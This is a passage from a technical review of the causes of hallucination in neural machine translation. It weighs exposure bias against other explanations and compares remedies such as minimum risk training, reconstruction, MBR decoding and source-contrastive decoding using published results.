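In correct translations, attention moved around the source during roughly the first quarter of the sentence and then settled. In hallucinations, it was on average concentrated from the first step. If one wrong word had set off the failure, as in exposure bias, attention should have looked normal at first and become fixed only afterwards. This early concentration suggests that something had already gone wrong before the model had a prefix to rely on, perhaps in the encoder's representation of the sentence. This fits Wang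 and Sennrich's finding that hallucination is common even with greedy decoding.

If the attention goes to the end marker, the decoder gets almost nothing from the source at the first step and has only a start marker to go on. It would then presumably choose a common opening from its training data, such as "Do not". But Onyshchuk and colleagues averaged over different types of hallucination, all on familiar text, and some may have started normally. Even after "Do not", the medical model could still have written "listen", and a model that relied less on its prefix might have been more likely to do so.

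## How strong is the case against exposure bias as the cause?

If early mistakes spoil the words that follow, translations should get worse from left to right. In most languages they do, and researchers had often blamed this error propagation. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by also training models that write the sentence from the last word to the first. If error propagation were the main cause, these models should do better on the right half of the sentence, which they write first.

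The table gives BLEU scores for each half of the translation. The scores are low because the researchers scored each half against the whole reference. The last two columns show how much each half gained when the model received the reference's words as its prefix, which removes any effect of earlier mistakes.

| Translation | Order of writing | Left half | Right half | Gain, left | Gain, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
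| German to English | Left to right | 10.17 | 8.39 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| German to English | Right to left | 9.41 | 7.83 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| English to Chinese | Left to right | 7.41 | 5.91 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| English to Chinese | Right to left | 7.01 | 5.77 | 2.82 | 1.77 |
| English to Japanese | Left to right | 7.90 | 8.70 | 2.01 | 2.82 |
| English to Japanese | Right to left | 7.45 | 9.24 | 1.50 | 1.35 |

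In English and Chinese translations, the left half is better whichever half the model writes first, while in Japanese the right half is better. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sentence structure, because English tends to put the main subject first and add details afterwards, and Japanese does the reverse. In the English, German and Chinese training data, the word pairs and triples in the left halves of sentences are more common than those in the right halves, which makes the left halves easier to predict.

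The table still gives evidence of error propagation, because the half written later gains more from correct prefixes in every row. But error propagation explains only part of the decline. For English written left to right, correct prefixes shrink the gap between the halves from 1.78 to 1.46 points, less than a fifth. For Chinese, they remove nearly two thirds of the gap. Even these gains may overstate the effect of error propagation, since a correct prefix also reveals which of several acceptable wordings the reference uses.

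This is a good argument against blaming error propagation for the general decline, but it has little bearing on hallucination. The models in the study were translating familiar text, where the first few words are seldom badly wrong. A hallucination also needn't get worse towards the end. For example, "Do not drive or use machines" is wrong from its first word, so its left half is no better than its right. Wang and Sennrich, who cite the study as part of the debate, conclude that the harm from exposure bias varies a lot between datasets.

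### Can a model recover from a bad prefix?

*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), later retitled *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, is a more direct challenge. They trained language models on Wikipedia articles, then gave a model the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 more from either real text or the model itself, and let it write another 20. If exposure bias were serious, the model should write much better text after the real tokens than after its own.

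The model's continuations were barely better when the preceding text (the prefix) was real than when the model had written it. On automatic measures such as BLEU, the difference was about 1% or less. Crowd workers rated the continuations from 0 to 5. With the shortest prefixes, quality averaged 3.74 after real text and 3.72 after the model's own. Consistency with the prefix fell more, from 3.43 to 3.31. If errors accumulate, both gaps should have grown with longer prefixes, but neither clearly did.

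He et al. also tested damaged prefixes. Replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones lowered BLEU by about 10%, and shuffling all the words had an effect of similar size. The effect faded as the model wrote more text after the shuffled prefix, a pattern they call self-recovery.

The model mainly recovered fluency. An article can be continued in many correct ways, so the researchers calculated BLEU against 10,000 samples of real Wikipedia text. Any continuation with ordinary Wikipedia phrasing can score well, whatever it is about. In one example, the article was a biography of an air force officer, but random tokens had replaced even its opening. The model went on to write about a party official who "had died that same day of mild cancer of the left foot". This continuation was grammatical, but the model couldn't return to the original subject because no information about the officer was left.

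In translation, returning to fluent text about something else is the failure that needs explaining. When the medical model continued "Do" with "not pass it.", it recovered fluency but not the meaning of the source, "Wir haben ihn gefunden." To recover the meaning, it would have had to use the source to identify what it hadn't yet translated. The consistency ratings come closer to measuring this kind of recovery, and they showed the larger loss, although He and colleagues point out that errors in the model's prefix probably lowered those ratings too.

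Having a source sentence may make it easier for a model to recover from its mistakes. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that the words already written matter less when the model can also consult a source, especially through attention. *Autoregressive Text Generation Beyond Feedback Loops* (2019) argues that the strength of the bias depends on how informative the previous words are, which in turn depends on what other context the model has. This is reassuring only for familiar text. If the source is unfamiliar and the model can extract little from it, a translation model is in much the same position as a language model with no source. The argument then predicts that exposure bias will do most harm outside the training domain, as Wang and Sennrich also propose.

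He and colleagues also doubt that teacher forcing could produce a model that predicts worst after the prefixes it generates most often. They imagine two-letter sentences, each letter A or B, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time, and its error on the next letter is 0.4 after A and zero after B. Its average error is 0.2 after prefixes from real sentences and 0.36 after prefixes it generates. But a model would normally learn to start with A that often only if many of its training sentences did, and then it should predict well after A.

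For a translation model, however, the situation includes the source as well as the prefix. The prefix "Do not" is common in the medical model's training data, but when the source is scripture, the two together form a situation that did not occur in training.

The experiments by He and colleagues also mostly used random sampling, whereas translation systems use greedy decoding or beam search, so the small losses they measured may not apply to translation. The question isn't settled even for language models, since Arora and colleagues found that errors accumulate and make the generated text worse.

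### Is exposure bias ordinary failure to generalise?

Schmidt goes further and questions whether exposure bias is a separate problem from poor generalisation. A model with enough capacity can match its training data under teacher forcing, so if it then writes bad sentences, it has failed to generalise beyond that data. Most proposed remedies replace or alter the correct prefixes in training, which Schmidt regards as a form of regularisation, a way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. The remedies also tend to make the model assign higher probability to unseen text, so an improvement doesn't show that they reduced exposure bias in particular.

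Schmidt defines the failure as one of generalisation "with respect to" some measure other than likelihood. A model's likelihood score depends only on the probability it gives to the sentences in the test set, so a sensible new sentence and a malformed one lower the score equally if the model gives both the same probability. Anyone who objects to the malformed sentence is applying another standard, usually without stating it, and for hallucination that standard is adequacy.

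A medical model that mistranslates scripture has failed to generalise, more or less by definition. But that description doesn't specify whether the model fails on the unfamiliar source alone or on the source together with a wrong prefix, and only the second would involve exposure bias.

If Schmidt is right, other regularisers should reduce hallucination about as well as training on the model's own outputs does. The evidence is mixed. In Wang and Sennrich's experiment, label smoothing, a regulariser, reduced hallucination much less than minimum risk training (MRT) did, even though it raised BLEU on unfamiliar text more. But in Voita and colleagues' experiment, just putting random words in the training prefixes increased a model's use of the source, which is consistent with Schmidt's view.

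### What else minimum risk training changes

Minimum risk training (MRT) trains the model on prefixes it generated itself, but it also replaces the word-by-word loss with a score for the whole translation. It can also make words that were already the most likely even more likely. Any of these changes might explain why hallucinations became rarer.

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested whether the reward matters. They used REINFORCE, a relative of MRT that samples from the model and raises the probability of each sample in proportion to its reward. Their German–English Transformer scored 30.31 BLEU before this training and 30.73 after it, with a reward based on BLEU. When they instead set every reward to 1, so that good and bad translations counted the same, it scored 30.72.

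Their explanation is sharpening, in which training makes the model's already probable words still more probable, because the samples consist mostly of those words. After training with the BLEU-based reward, the average entropy of the next-word probabilities (a measure of how spread out they are) fell from 3.45 to 2.82. In simulations, the correct word became the model's first choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. In the real model, when the correct word wasn't ranked first, it was ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

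Choshen and colleagues studied MRT itself only through simulations and a proof. In the simulations, MRT had the same difficulty promoting words from third place or lower, but it caused little sharpening. They also proved that MRT, as researchers usually apply it, doesn't maximise the expected reward. In an example with three possible outputs, the best value of the model's single parameter is 0.25, but MRT settles at about 0.295. This is a fair criticism of the theory behind MRT, but it doesn't rule out useful results.

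The constant-reward experiment is also a problem for the simplest version of the exposure bias explanation. The model still trained on its own outputs, but good and bad ones received the same reward. If the model sampled "Do not pass it.", training would make that translation more probable. Exposure to its own mistakes therefore isn't enough, and the model must also learn what it should have written or which samples to avoid.

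Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the comparison in two settings, further training a German–English model on TED talks in both. In the first, the model had already trained on those talks. In the second, it had trained on a general collection, and the talks were new to it. The table gives BLEU with a beam of 5 and the rise in the average probability of the model's most probable word, which measures sharpening.

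| Further training | Talks familiar: BLEU | Sharpening | Talks new: BLEU | Sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | | 20.35 | |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 1% | 20.35 | 115% |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 25% | 22.62 | 89% |
| MRT | 34.68 | 33% | 27.08 | 104% |

On new talks, the constant reward sharpened the model most, but scores fell at the learning rate used for the other methods, which is presumably why the table repeats the starting score. A lower rate gained only 0.09 points. The constant reward also lowered the average probability of the correct word by 0.12, while MRT raised it by 0.13. Subtracting the average reward, so that training could also make bad samples less likely, raised REINFORCE's score from 22.62 to 24.53. So the reward clearly matters when the model has something to learn from it.

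The evidence is weaker for talks from the familiar domain. MRT raised BLEU by about half a point, and the constant reward didn't raise it at all. But the constant reward hardly sharpened the model on these talks, so this was a weak test of whether sharpening can raise BLEU.

Wang and Sennrich applied MRT only to medical text, so their experiment was closer to the familiar setting. The large gains on new talks show that a model can learn from rewards, but they don't explain why more training on medical leaflets would make a model hallucinate less on scripture.

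Sharpening might explain part of that result. It increases the leading candidate's advantage, which makes beam search behave more like greedy decoding, and the original models hallucinated less with greedy decoding. With a beam of 4, the MRT models hallucinated about as often as the original models did with greedy decoding. But sharpening can't change greedy output if it preserves the ranking of the words by probability, and MRT seemed to reduce hallucinations with greedy decoding too. That reduction was three or four points, and the samples are too small to rule out chance.

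The distractor comparison is better evidence that MRT did more than sharpen the model's predictions. MRT raised the probability of later words more in correct translations than in unrelated medical sentences, although the original model did not clearly favor either. Sharpening alone would presumably have raised both about equally, unless the correct translations contained more of the words the model already ranked first.

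Changing the training objective can also bring some of the benefits without training the model on its own prefixes. Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, trained only on reference texts but gave more weight to words the model was already confident about. Their models did better than models trained the ordinary way or with REINFORCE-style methods on translation and two other tasks, and were less sensitive to the decoding method.

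### An experiment to separate the causes

A fair test would change only the prefixes used in training. The training data doesn't contain the correct next word after a wrong prefix, but a second, stronger translation model could act as a teacher and supply next-word probabilities for any prefix. Two copies of the medical model would then train on the same medical sources, with the same loss and number of samples. One copy would train on correct prefixes and the other on prefixes it generated itself.

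A third copy could train on prefixes containing another model's mistakes. If it improved as much as the second, training on a model's own mistakes would have no special value, and Schmidt's account would be more plausible. Annotators who didn't know which copy had produced a translation would count hallucinations in the four unfamiliar domains, with both greedy decoding and beam search. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hallucination rate from 35% to 29%, they would need to grade about 950 sentences per copy, nearly twice as many as Wang and Sennrich's annotators did.

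Lin, Wohlwend and colleagues (2020) ran part of this experiment in *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning*. They trained small translation models to match a larger teacher's next-word probabilities, and varied where the prefixes came from. In the last column, training starts with human translations and gradually replaces many of them with the student's own. The scores are BLEU with a beam size of 5.

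| Student and task | Human prefixes | Teacher's prefixes | Human and student's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-layer recurrent, German–English | 34.8 | 34.8 | 35.4 |
| 2-layer recurrent, German–English | 33.8 | 33.7 | 34.5 |
| 2-layer Transformer, German–English | 34.2 | 34.4 | 34.8 |
| 4-layer recurrent, English–German | 24.5 | 25.3 | 25.9 |

With the loss held constant, using the student's own prefixes instead of human ones adds 0.6 to 1.4 points, which is the cleanest evidence that they help a translation model. Changing the loss can also produce a large gain, since training on the teacher's probabilities had already raised the three-layer student from 31.2 to 34.8 with the same prefixes. For English–German, over half of the gain in the table also came just from using the teacher's translations.

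Lin and colleagues tested on familiar text and didn't count hallucinations. Their student models also saw more varied prefixes for each source, which could work as regularisation. No one seems to have published a version of the experiment that tests on unfamiliar text and counts hallucinations.

Korakakis and Vlachos fine-tuned models with scheduled sampling, which changes the prefixes but keeps the ordinary loss. A German–English Transformer improved from 34.08 to 34.65 BLEU. Its use of the source also fell less steeply over the course of a sentence, whether the prefix was its own output or random.

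When given correct prefixes at test time, the original model's score rose to 35.96, so using its own prefixes had lowered its score by at most about two points on familiar text. The fine-tuned model's score fell to 29.84, apparently because it had learned to rely less on all prefixes, correct or not, rather than specifically to recover from its mistakes. This supports the claim that ordinary models rely heavily on their prefixes. But scheduled sampling trains a model to predict the next reference word even when that word no longer fits the prefix, so the training method itself encourages the model to rely less on prefixes. Penalizing changes to the parameters that mattered most for correct prefixes made the drop smaller, and the model then scored 35.19 with its own prefixes and 33.17 with correct ones.

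### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has measured the effect of exposure bias mostly outside translation, and the largest effects reported are in speech. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to turn tokens from a noisy recording into tokens for a clean one. One model's word error rate rose from 18.29% with correct prefixes to 37.50% with its own. Turning off teacher forcing for the last five rounds of training lowered the rate to 23.97%, which closed about 70% of the gap.

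In this task, as in translation, the model had access to the input throughout, so access to a source doesn't by itself protect a model from its own mistakes. But this model predicts several tokens at each step, which makes an error at any given step more likely, and Della Libera and colleagues note that earlier studies found little harm from exposure bias in text.

*KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, still attributes accumulating errors to exposure bias and lists training on the student's own prefixes as a remedy. Work on language models suggests there are other remedies. *DistillLens* (2026) reports much less exposure bias than standard distillation while training only on fixed text, although methods that use the student's own outputs still gave better results. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), well-tuned training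 on the teachers' text transferred their skills about as well as training on the student's outputs.

One matched comparison even favours training on correct prefixes. In *S2LMR*, Hu and Ji (2026) studied models that search a very long text for several pieces of evidence, one after another. A model trained on its own earlier choices ranked a wrong passage above the right one in 12 of 100 examples, compared with 4 for a matched model trained on correct choices. The gap is small for 100 examples, but Hu and Ji plausibly attribute it to training labels that may no longer make sense after a wrong choice.

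A teacher model can supply better labels, but its guidance becomes less reliable when it must continue from a student's prefixes, particularly long ones. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) found this in mathematical reasoning, and also found that it helps to train the teacher on such prefixes first. A teacher in the translation experiment would face the same difficulty. Lin and colleagues found that a strong Transformer could finish a weaker model's partial translations well enough to raise BLEU from 28.6 to 31.4, but the weaker model was translating familiar text. Even an excellent teacher has no good way to finish a translation of "We found him" that the student has begun with "Do not pass".

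## What do other remedies reveal about the cause?

Minimum risk training lowered the medical model's hallucination rate from 35% to 29%. Müller and colleagues had already reported the same reduction on the same data with a method meant to preserve the source's meaning, not to address exposure bias. They also tested remedies aimed at other suspected causes. A remedy can work for reasons its designers didn't intend, so its success is only indirect evidence about the cause. If a remedy fails, it may just have been too weak.

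### Rebuilding the source from the translation

If a model ignores its source, nobody can work out the source from the translation. For example, a reader couldn't tell from "Do not drive or use machines" that the source was a verse about people who deny the truth. Reconstruction therefore trains the model to translate a German sentence into English and then recover the German from the English. The loss grows if the model gives the original German words a low probability.

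In an earlier version of the method, the model rebuilt the source from the decoder's internal vectors. Müller and colleagues found this too easy, since the reconstruction loss soon became negligible. The decoder could keep a copy of the source in part of its vectors without using it to translate. They therefore had the model rebuild the source from the words of a translation it had sampled. They first trained one model to translate in both directions, then continued training with the reconstruction loss added to the usual one.

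The table compares this with their other remedies. The last column is for German–Romansh models trained mostly on legal text, and the others are for German–English models trained on medical text.

| System | Hallucinations, other domains | BLEU, other domains | BLEU, medical | BLEU, Romansh blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 35% | 11.7 | 61.5 | 18.9 |
| Random word splits | 37% | 11.2 | 61.4 | 20.1 |
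| Distillation | 33% | 13.1 | 61.1 | 19.3 |
| One model for both directions | not reported | 11.7 | 61.4 | 19.6 |
| Both directions, with reconstruction | 29% | 12.5 | 61.5 | 21.2 |
| Both directions, with reconstruction and reranking | not reported | 13.0 | 62.8 | 21.6 |

Reconstruction reduced the share of inadequate translations by five points on average, so most of the drop in hallucinations probably came from better adequacy. Fluency also fell somewhat. For the sentence about Turkish and Chinese production, the two-way model without reconstruction still produced "Chinese Hamster production". With reconstruction, the output no longer mentioned a hamster and the percentage was right, but Turkey became "thekei". If the annotator graded 400 sentences for each system, a gap of six points would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence for the reduction is only suggestive.

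The usual translation loss still uses teacher forcing, with correct prefixes. But the reconstruction loss depends on translations sampled from the model, so the model also gets some training on its own output. The experiment therefore can't fully separate how much reconstruction and this training each contributed to the six-point fall in hallucination.

### Random word splits and distillation

Subword regularisation targets weak encoding of unfamiliar words. It splits the training words into different pieces on each pass through the data, so "gefunden" might be "ge" and "funden" once and "gefund" and "en" the next time. With this method, the hallucination rate was 37%, indistinguishable from the original 35%. Fluency improved in some domains, but adequacy didn't. This result provides little evidence about whether weak encoding causes hallucination, because seeing a familiar word in new pieces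 doesn't teach a model the meaning of a word it has never seen.

Distillation shows that a remedy can improve BLEU without doing much about hallucination. Müller and colleagues trained a second model of the same size on the first model's translations of the medical sources. Distillation had already made image classifiers less sensitive to small, deliberately misleading changes. In translation, it raised BLEU on unfamiliar domains by 1.4 points, more than reconstruction did, but the hallucination rate fell by only two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

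Distillation is also relevant to exposure bias. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) argue that training a student on a teacher's beam search output gives it prefixes closer to those it will generate. If unfamiliar prefixes were the main problem, distillation might have helped more. But the teacher's translations of medical text are mostly good, so they would seldom contain a prefix that is badly wrong for its source.

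Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues trained student models on up to ten translations of each source, which exposed them to a wider range of prefixes. In most of the seven language pairs, these students seemed to hallucinate less than students trained on a single translation. The exception was English to Bambara, where the teacher model was poor and using ten beam search translations seemed to increase hallucination. The researchers estimated hallucination by how close the output was in meaning to the reference, and they tested on general text rather than a distant domain. The extra translations also made the training data more varied, so the benefit may not come from the prefixes.

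Distillation can also increase hallucination. Dankers and Raunak found that their student models looped more often than comparison models. Their modified procedure, Adaptive-SeqKD, reduces both memorisation and hallucination. What a student model learns depends on the translations it is trained on, so distillation alone doesn't isolate one cause.

### Checking whether the translation predicts the source

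Noisy-channel reranking is a remedy for explaining away, the failure in which a predictable prefix leaves the source with little influence. It takes a list of finished translations and scores each one again:

score = p(y | x)ᵃ · p(x | y)ᵇ · p(y)ᶜ

The first factor is the probability of the translation y given the source x. The second is the probability of the source given the translation, which a model trained in both directions can also compute. The third is the probability of the translation under a language model that isn't given the source. Müller and colleagues chose the exponents that worked best on medical text, which were 0.6, 0.32 and 0.08 for the reconstruction model.

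The following example uses invented probabilities, given as base-10 logarithms, with those exponents as weights.

| Candidate | Translation given source | Source given translation | Translation alone | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −4 | −25 | −8 | −11.0 |
| Correct translation | −6 | −12 | −14 | −8.6 |

By the ordinary score, the hallucination is 100 times as probable as the correct translation. Reranking places it below the correct translation because a verse about truth is very hard to predict from a sentence about machines.

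The gains from reranking were small. Reranking 50 candidates raised the reconstruction model's BLEU score on unfamiliar domains from 12.5 to 13.0, and raised the score of the two-way model without reconstruction from 11.7 to 11.8. The gain was larger for Romansh, where the two-way model improved from 19.6 to 21.4. Müller and colleagues didn't report hallucination rates for reranked output.

These results aren't strong evidence against explaining away. Reranking can't help if none of the 50 candidates is a reasonable translation, and Müller and colleagues suspect that the candidates were too similar. They also found that the best exponents differed greatly between domains. Exponents tuned to the unfamiliar text could have added another 0.5 to 1 BLEU point, but a developer can't tune for a domain without knowing it in advance.

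### Writing a word-for-word version first

A model could also learn a procedure that works in any domain. In *Progressive Translation*, Wang, Liu and Lam (2023) trained models to write two intermediate versions before the final translation. The first replaces each source word with its most frequent translation, and the second puts those words into the order of the target language. For "Das ist sie.", the model would write "That is she.", then "That she is." and finally "There she is." The researchers hoped these steps would stop a model from relying on patterns that hold only in the training domain.

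The intermediate versions also lengthen the prefix and create a new opportunity for exposure bias, because the model may get them wrong when translating. Wang and colleagues therefore also trained models to write the three versions in all six possible orders, with a marker in the source indicating which order to use. A model trained this way doesn't always have the same earlier version to copy from.

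They tested this on a German–English model trained on TED talks. On IT, legal and medical text, the ordinary model scored 13.9 BLEU. The score fell to 7.9 with both intermediate versions in a fixed order and rose to 16.6 with all six orders. This supports the claim that models come to depend on earlier text that is reliable only in training. But fixed-order training was very unstable, with large differences between repeated runs, and learning six tasks instead of one may have helped in other ways.

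Two students graded the translations for fluency and adequacy, making about 3,000 judgements across ten systems. The simple version of Progressive Translation writes only a word-for-word rendering before the translation. The full version produces a translation in each of the six orders and picks the one most similar to the others. Each table cell gives the hallucination rate on unfamiliar domains, then the BLEU score.

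| Training method | Trained on talks | Trained on medical text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11% / 13.9 | 39% / 11.0 |
| Extra tasks with less informative prefixes | 9% / 14.7 | 30% / 12.6 |
| Synthetic training sentences | 6% / 15.4 | 28% / 12.1 |
| Progressive Translation, simple | 5% / 16.1 | 28% / 12.1 |
| Progressive Translation, full | 7% / 17.0 | 30% / 12.6 |

For the medical models, each of the four remedies reduced hallucination by 9 to 11 points. With about 300 judgements per system, reductions of that size are unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences between the remedies could be, and so could the drop from 11% to 9% for the talks. The students agreed only moderately (kappa was 0.48 for adequacy and 0.30 for fluency), so the comparisons are more reliable than the exact rates.

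The similar results come from quite different methods. The extra tasks make the prefix a poorer guide to the next word, as random target words do, so they target the model's over-reliance on the prefix. SSMBA creates synthetic sentences by corrupting existing ones and having another model repair them. This widens the range of training text but isn't designed to change how much the model relies on its prefix. If over-reliance on the prefix were the only important cause, SSMBA should have done much worse than the extra tasks.

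Each remedy may reduce a different cause of hallucination, or all four may work mainly as regularisation, by giving the model more varied training examples. Combining them could help to decide between these explanations, because remedies that act on separate causes should reduce hallucination further when used together, while the effects of two regularisers might overlap. Müller and colleagues combined reconstruction with random word splits, which raised BLEU on unfamiliar domains to 13.2, but they reported no hallucination rate for the combination.

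The amount of training data matters too. Wang and colleagues trained models on film subtitles and tested them on the other four domains. With 200,000 sentence pairs, the full version beat the ordinary model by 4.3 BLEU points on unfamiliar text. With 20 million pairs, its lead fell to 0.9 points, and it scored 1.6 points lower than the ordinary model on subtitles. This fits the theoretical argument that teacher forcing does harm only when combined with some other limitation, although the researchers didn't measure hallucination in this test.

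### Choosing the translation most like the others

Minimum Bayes risk decoding is the selection method that Müller and Sennrich applied to the medical model. For each of n random samples, the system calculates the average similarity to all of them:

average similarity of sᵢ = (1/n) · [u(sᵢ, s₁) + u(sᵢ, s₂) + … + u(sᵢ, sₙ)]

Here s₁ to sₙ are the samples and u is a measure of similarity, usually chrF in the experiments. The system outputs the sample with the highest average similarity to the others. Suppose that three of four samples are rough attempts at a verse and the fourth is a sentence about machines. If the three attempts have a similarity of 0.5 to each other and 0.1 to the fourth, each attempt averages 0.37 and the fourth averages 0.1, so the system outputs one of the attempts. But if three of the four were similar leaflet sentences, it would output one of those. The method works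 only when hallucinations are uncommon among the samples or differ from one another.

With the medical model, this remedy reduced hallucinations and scored higher than beam search in two of the four unfamiliar domains. Sennrich, Vamvas and Mohammadshahi (2023) say in *Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* that the 1% limit in the paper's rule for counting hallucinations was a typing error, and they use a chrF2 limit of 10 on the 100-point scale. The original count was therefore probably much less restrictive than it appeared. Guerreiro and colleagues, who found the rule nearly useless on familiar text, had apparently tested the misprinted version.

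Müller and Sennrich followed up an argument by Eikema and Aziz that many faults of neural translation come from searching for the single most probable output, not from the model or its training. In their most striking result, when about 10% of the training targets were copies of the source, around half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% for minimum Bayes risk decoding. Both methods used the same network, so beam search had greatly amplified the fault.

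However, beam search can't be the whole cause of hallucination, because single random samples from the medical model also contained more hallucinations than the output of minimum Bayes risk decoding. The samples are also generated from the model's own prefixes, so exposure bias is still present, and minimum Bayes risk decoding may only be discarding the worst effects of that bias.

### Subtracting what a random source would predict

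Source-contrastive decoding acts directly on the prior. At each step, the model predicts the next word twice, once with the real source x and once with a random, unrelated source x′. The system then looks for the translation with the lowest cost:

cost = − Σ log [ p(word | x, prefix) − λ · p(word | x′, prefix) ]

The sum runs over the words of the translation, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Sennrich and colleagues set λ to 0.7, so a word that is just as probable with a random source keeps only 30% of its probability.

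For example, suppose the medical model has written "Do not" and gives "drive" a probability of 0.3 with either source. It gives "listen" 0.1 with the verse and 0.0005 with the random source. After the subtraction, "drive" has 0.09 and "listen" just under 0.1, so "listen" ranks first. If the verse had raised "listen" only to 0.01, "drive" would still rank first. The method can correct for a prior that outweighs evidence from the source, but only if the model has extracted that evidence.

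The penalty also accumulates. If seven words in a row don't depend on the source, their combined probability falls to 0.3⁷, about one part in 4,600. This could stop an unrelated sentence from outranking a correct translation in beam search. The correct translation also loses probability wherever its next word is predictable from the prefix, but at least some of its words should depend on the source.

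Sennrich and colleagues tested the method on two multilingual models, M2M-100 and the smaller SMaLL-100, in 57 translation directions, most of them involving languages with little training data. The table gives the share of outputs that scored below 10 on chrF2 and the share with repeated phrases that suggest a loop.

| Model | Very low score: before / after | Loops: before / after |
|---|---|---|
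| M2M-100 | 7.3% / 2.4% | 9.3% / 2.0% |
| SMaLL-100 | 5.6% / 2.5% | 5.9% / 2.0% |

Some of the low-scoring outputs were in the wrong language. Also subtracting a prediction made for the wrong target language reduced the M2M-100 figures to 1.2% and 0.7%. The benefit was mostly where the models were weak. Source-contrastive decoding raised M2M-100's average chrF2 score from 28.8 to 31.4 for a group of directions mostly between low-resource languages, but lowered it from 61.3 to 60.8 for English, French and German.

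Since the network didn't change, the results suggest that it often had usable information about the source that ordinary decoding didn't use. But the test covered low-resource languages, not unfamiliar domains, and the medical model might extract much less information from scripture. The method also penalises a strong prior and over-reliance caused by exposure bias in the same way, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

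A successful remedy can be misleading about the cause, as a similar method for models that describe images shows. These models sometimes mention objects that aren't in the picture. To reduce such errors, contrastive decoding takes a model's usual scores and subtracts the scores it gives for a damaged image or otherwise weakened input. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether this subtraction suppresses invented objects in three versions of the method. When models had to say whether an object was present, the size of the correction was barely related to whether they were hallucinating, which explained less than 3% of its variation.

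For image captions, most of the improvement came from an accompanying rule that discards improbable words before sampling, which makes random sampling behave more like greedy decoding. When Bendre and colleagues kept the rule but replaced the subtraction with random noise of similar size, the results were at least as good.

This explanation doesn't seem to apply to translation, because Sennrich and colleagues compared their method with ordinary beam search and didn't use that rule. But they didn't test random noise as a control, which would show whether the prediction from a random source matters or whether almost any disturbance of the probabilities would break up loops and stock phrases.

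### Translating suspicious sentences again

DeHallucinator, the method of Guerreiro and colleagues, flags a translation as suspicious if the model gave its words a low average log-probability. Only then does it translate the sentence ten more times, using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and is normally used only in training. It keeps the one of the ten with the highest score from COMET-QE, a quality measure. COMET-QE was poor at detecting hallucinations but good enough to choose between translations of the same sentence.

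Professional translators checked the results for 200 flagged sentences. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations became about a third as common. Almost all the translations that were initially correct stayed correct. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations result from "bad luck" during generation rather than a profound defect in the model. In most cases, a slightly altered version of the network could translate the sentence.

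This is good evidence that the encoder hadn't failed completely on those sentences. It also fits the idea that the prior and the evidence from the source are often nearly balanced. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair, which suggests a more stable fault. Guerreiro and colleagues think these may come from sentences, or near copies of them, in the training data.

Dale and colleagues repeated the procedure with other ways of choosing among the ten translations. Choosing the one with the highest source contribution, as measured by ALTI+, reduced hallucinations about as much as COMET-QE did, without any outside model. Choosing the one closest in meaning to the source worked best, leaving hallucinations in 16% of the sentences, compared with 22% for COMET-QE. The source contribution result supports a link between hallucination and weak use of the source, but the researchers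 only selected translations with a higher source share and didn't make the network use the source more.

Both experiments used text from the training domain. Given scripture, the medical model might produce ten different leaflet sentences. The detector might not flag the first one, since low probability did not signal a problem on European law.

Generating new translations and choosing among them also seems to work for a more recent system. In 2025, *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* tested several of these remedies on ALMA-7B-R, a large language model adapted for translation. The researchers took English news sentences that had led to hallucinations in five target languages and generated 40 new translations of each. By an automatic measure, choosing the translation closest in meaning to the source repaired 99.6%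 of the cases, and the best form of minimum Bayes risk decoding repaired 98.2%.

Switching to a conventional translation model repaired 96.5% of ALMA's hallucinations, even though that model hallucinated about 14 times as often on news overall. The sentences can't have been especially difficult, since the conventional model, and usually ALMA itself on another attempt, could translate them acceptably.

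The researchers then trained ALMA on the repaired translations and compared different losses on the same sentences. The table gives the average hallucination rate across the five languages.

| Further training | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.127% |
| Ordinary loss on the repaired translations | 0.078% |
| Preference loss only | 3.556% |
| Both losses | 0.005% |

The ordinary loss uses teacher forcing. It reduced hallucinations on average, mainly because of Chinese, but they became more frequent in Czech, German and Icelandic. The preference loss rewards the model for giving the repaired translation a higher probability than its own hallucination. Used alone, it reduced hallucinations in four languages but failed badly in Russian, where the model produced almost 84,000. A model can satisfy this loss by lowering the probability of both translations, as long as the hallucination's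 falls further, which may be why the preference loss also needed the ordinary loss.

Training on correct examples alone therefore helped much less than training on them together with the model's own mistakes. This would be expected if teacher forcing gives a model too little practice in rejecting bad outputs. But the preference loss also compares whole translations, as minimum risk training does, so the experiment doesn't show that practice with wrong prefixes made the difference. A control could use the same loss with hallucinations from another model. If those worked equally well, the benefit would come from learning what a bad translation looks like, not from correcting the model's own typical errors.

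## Do multilingual models and large language models fail in the same way?

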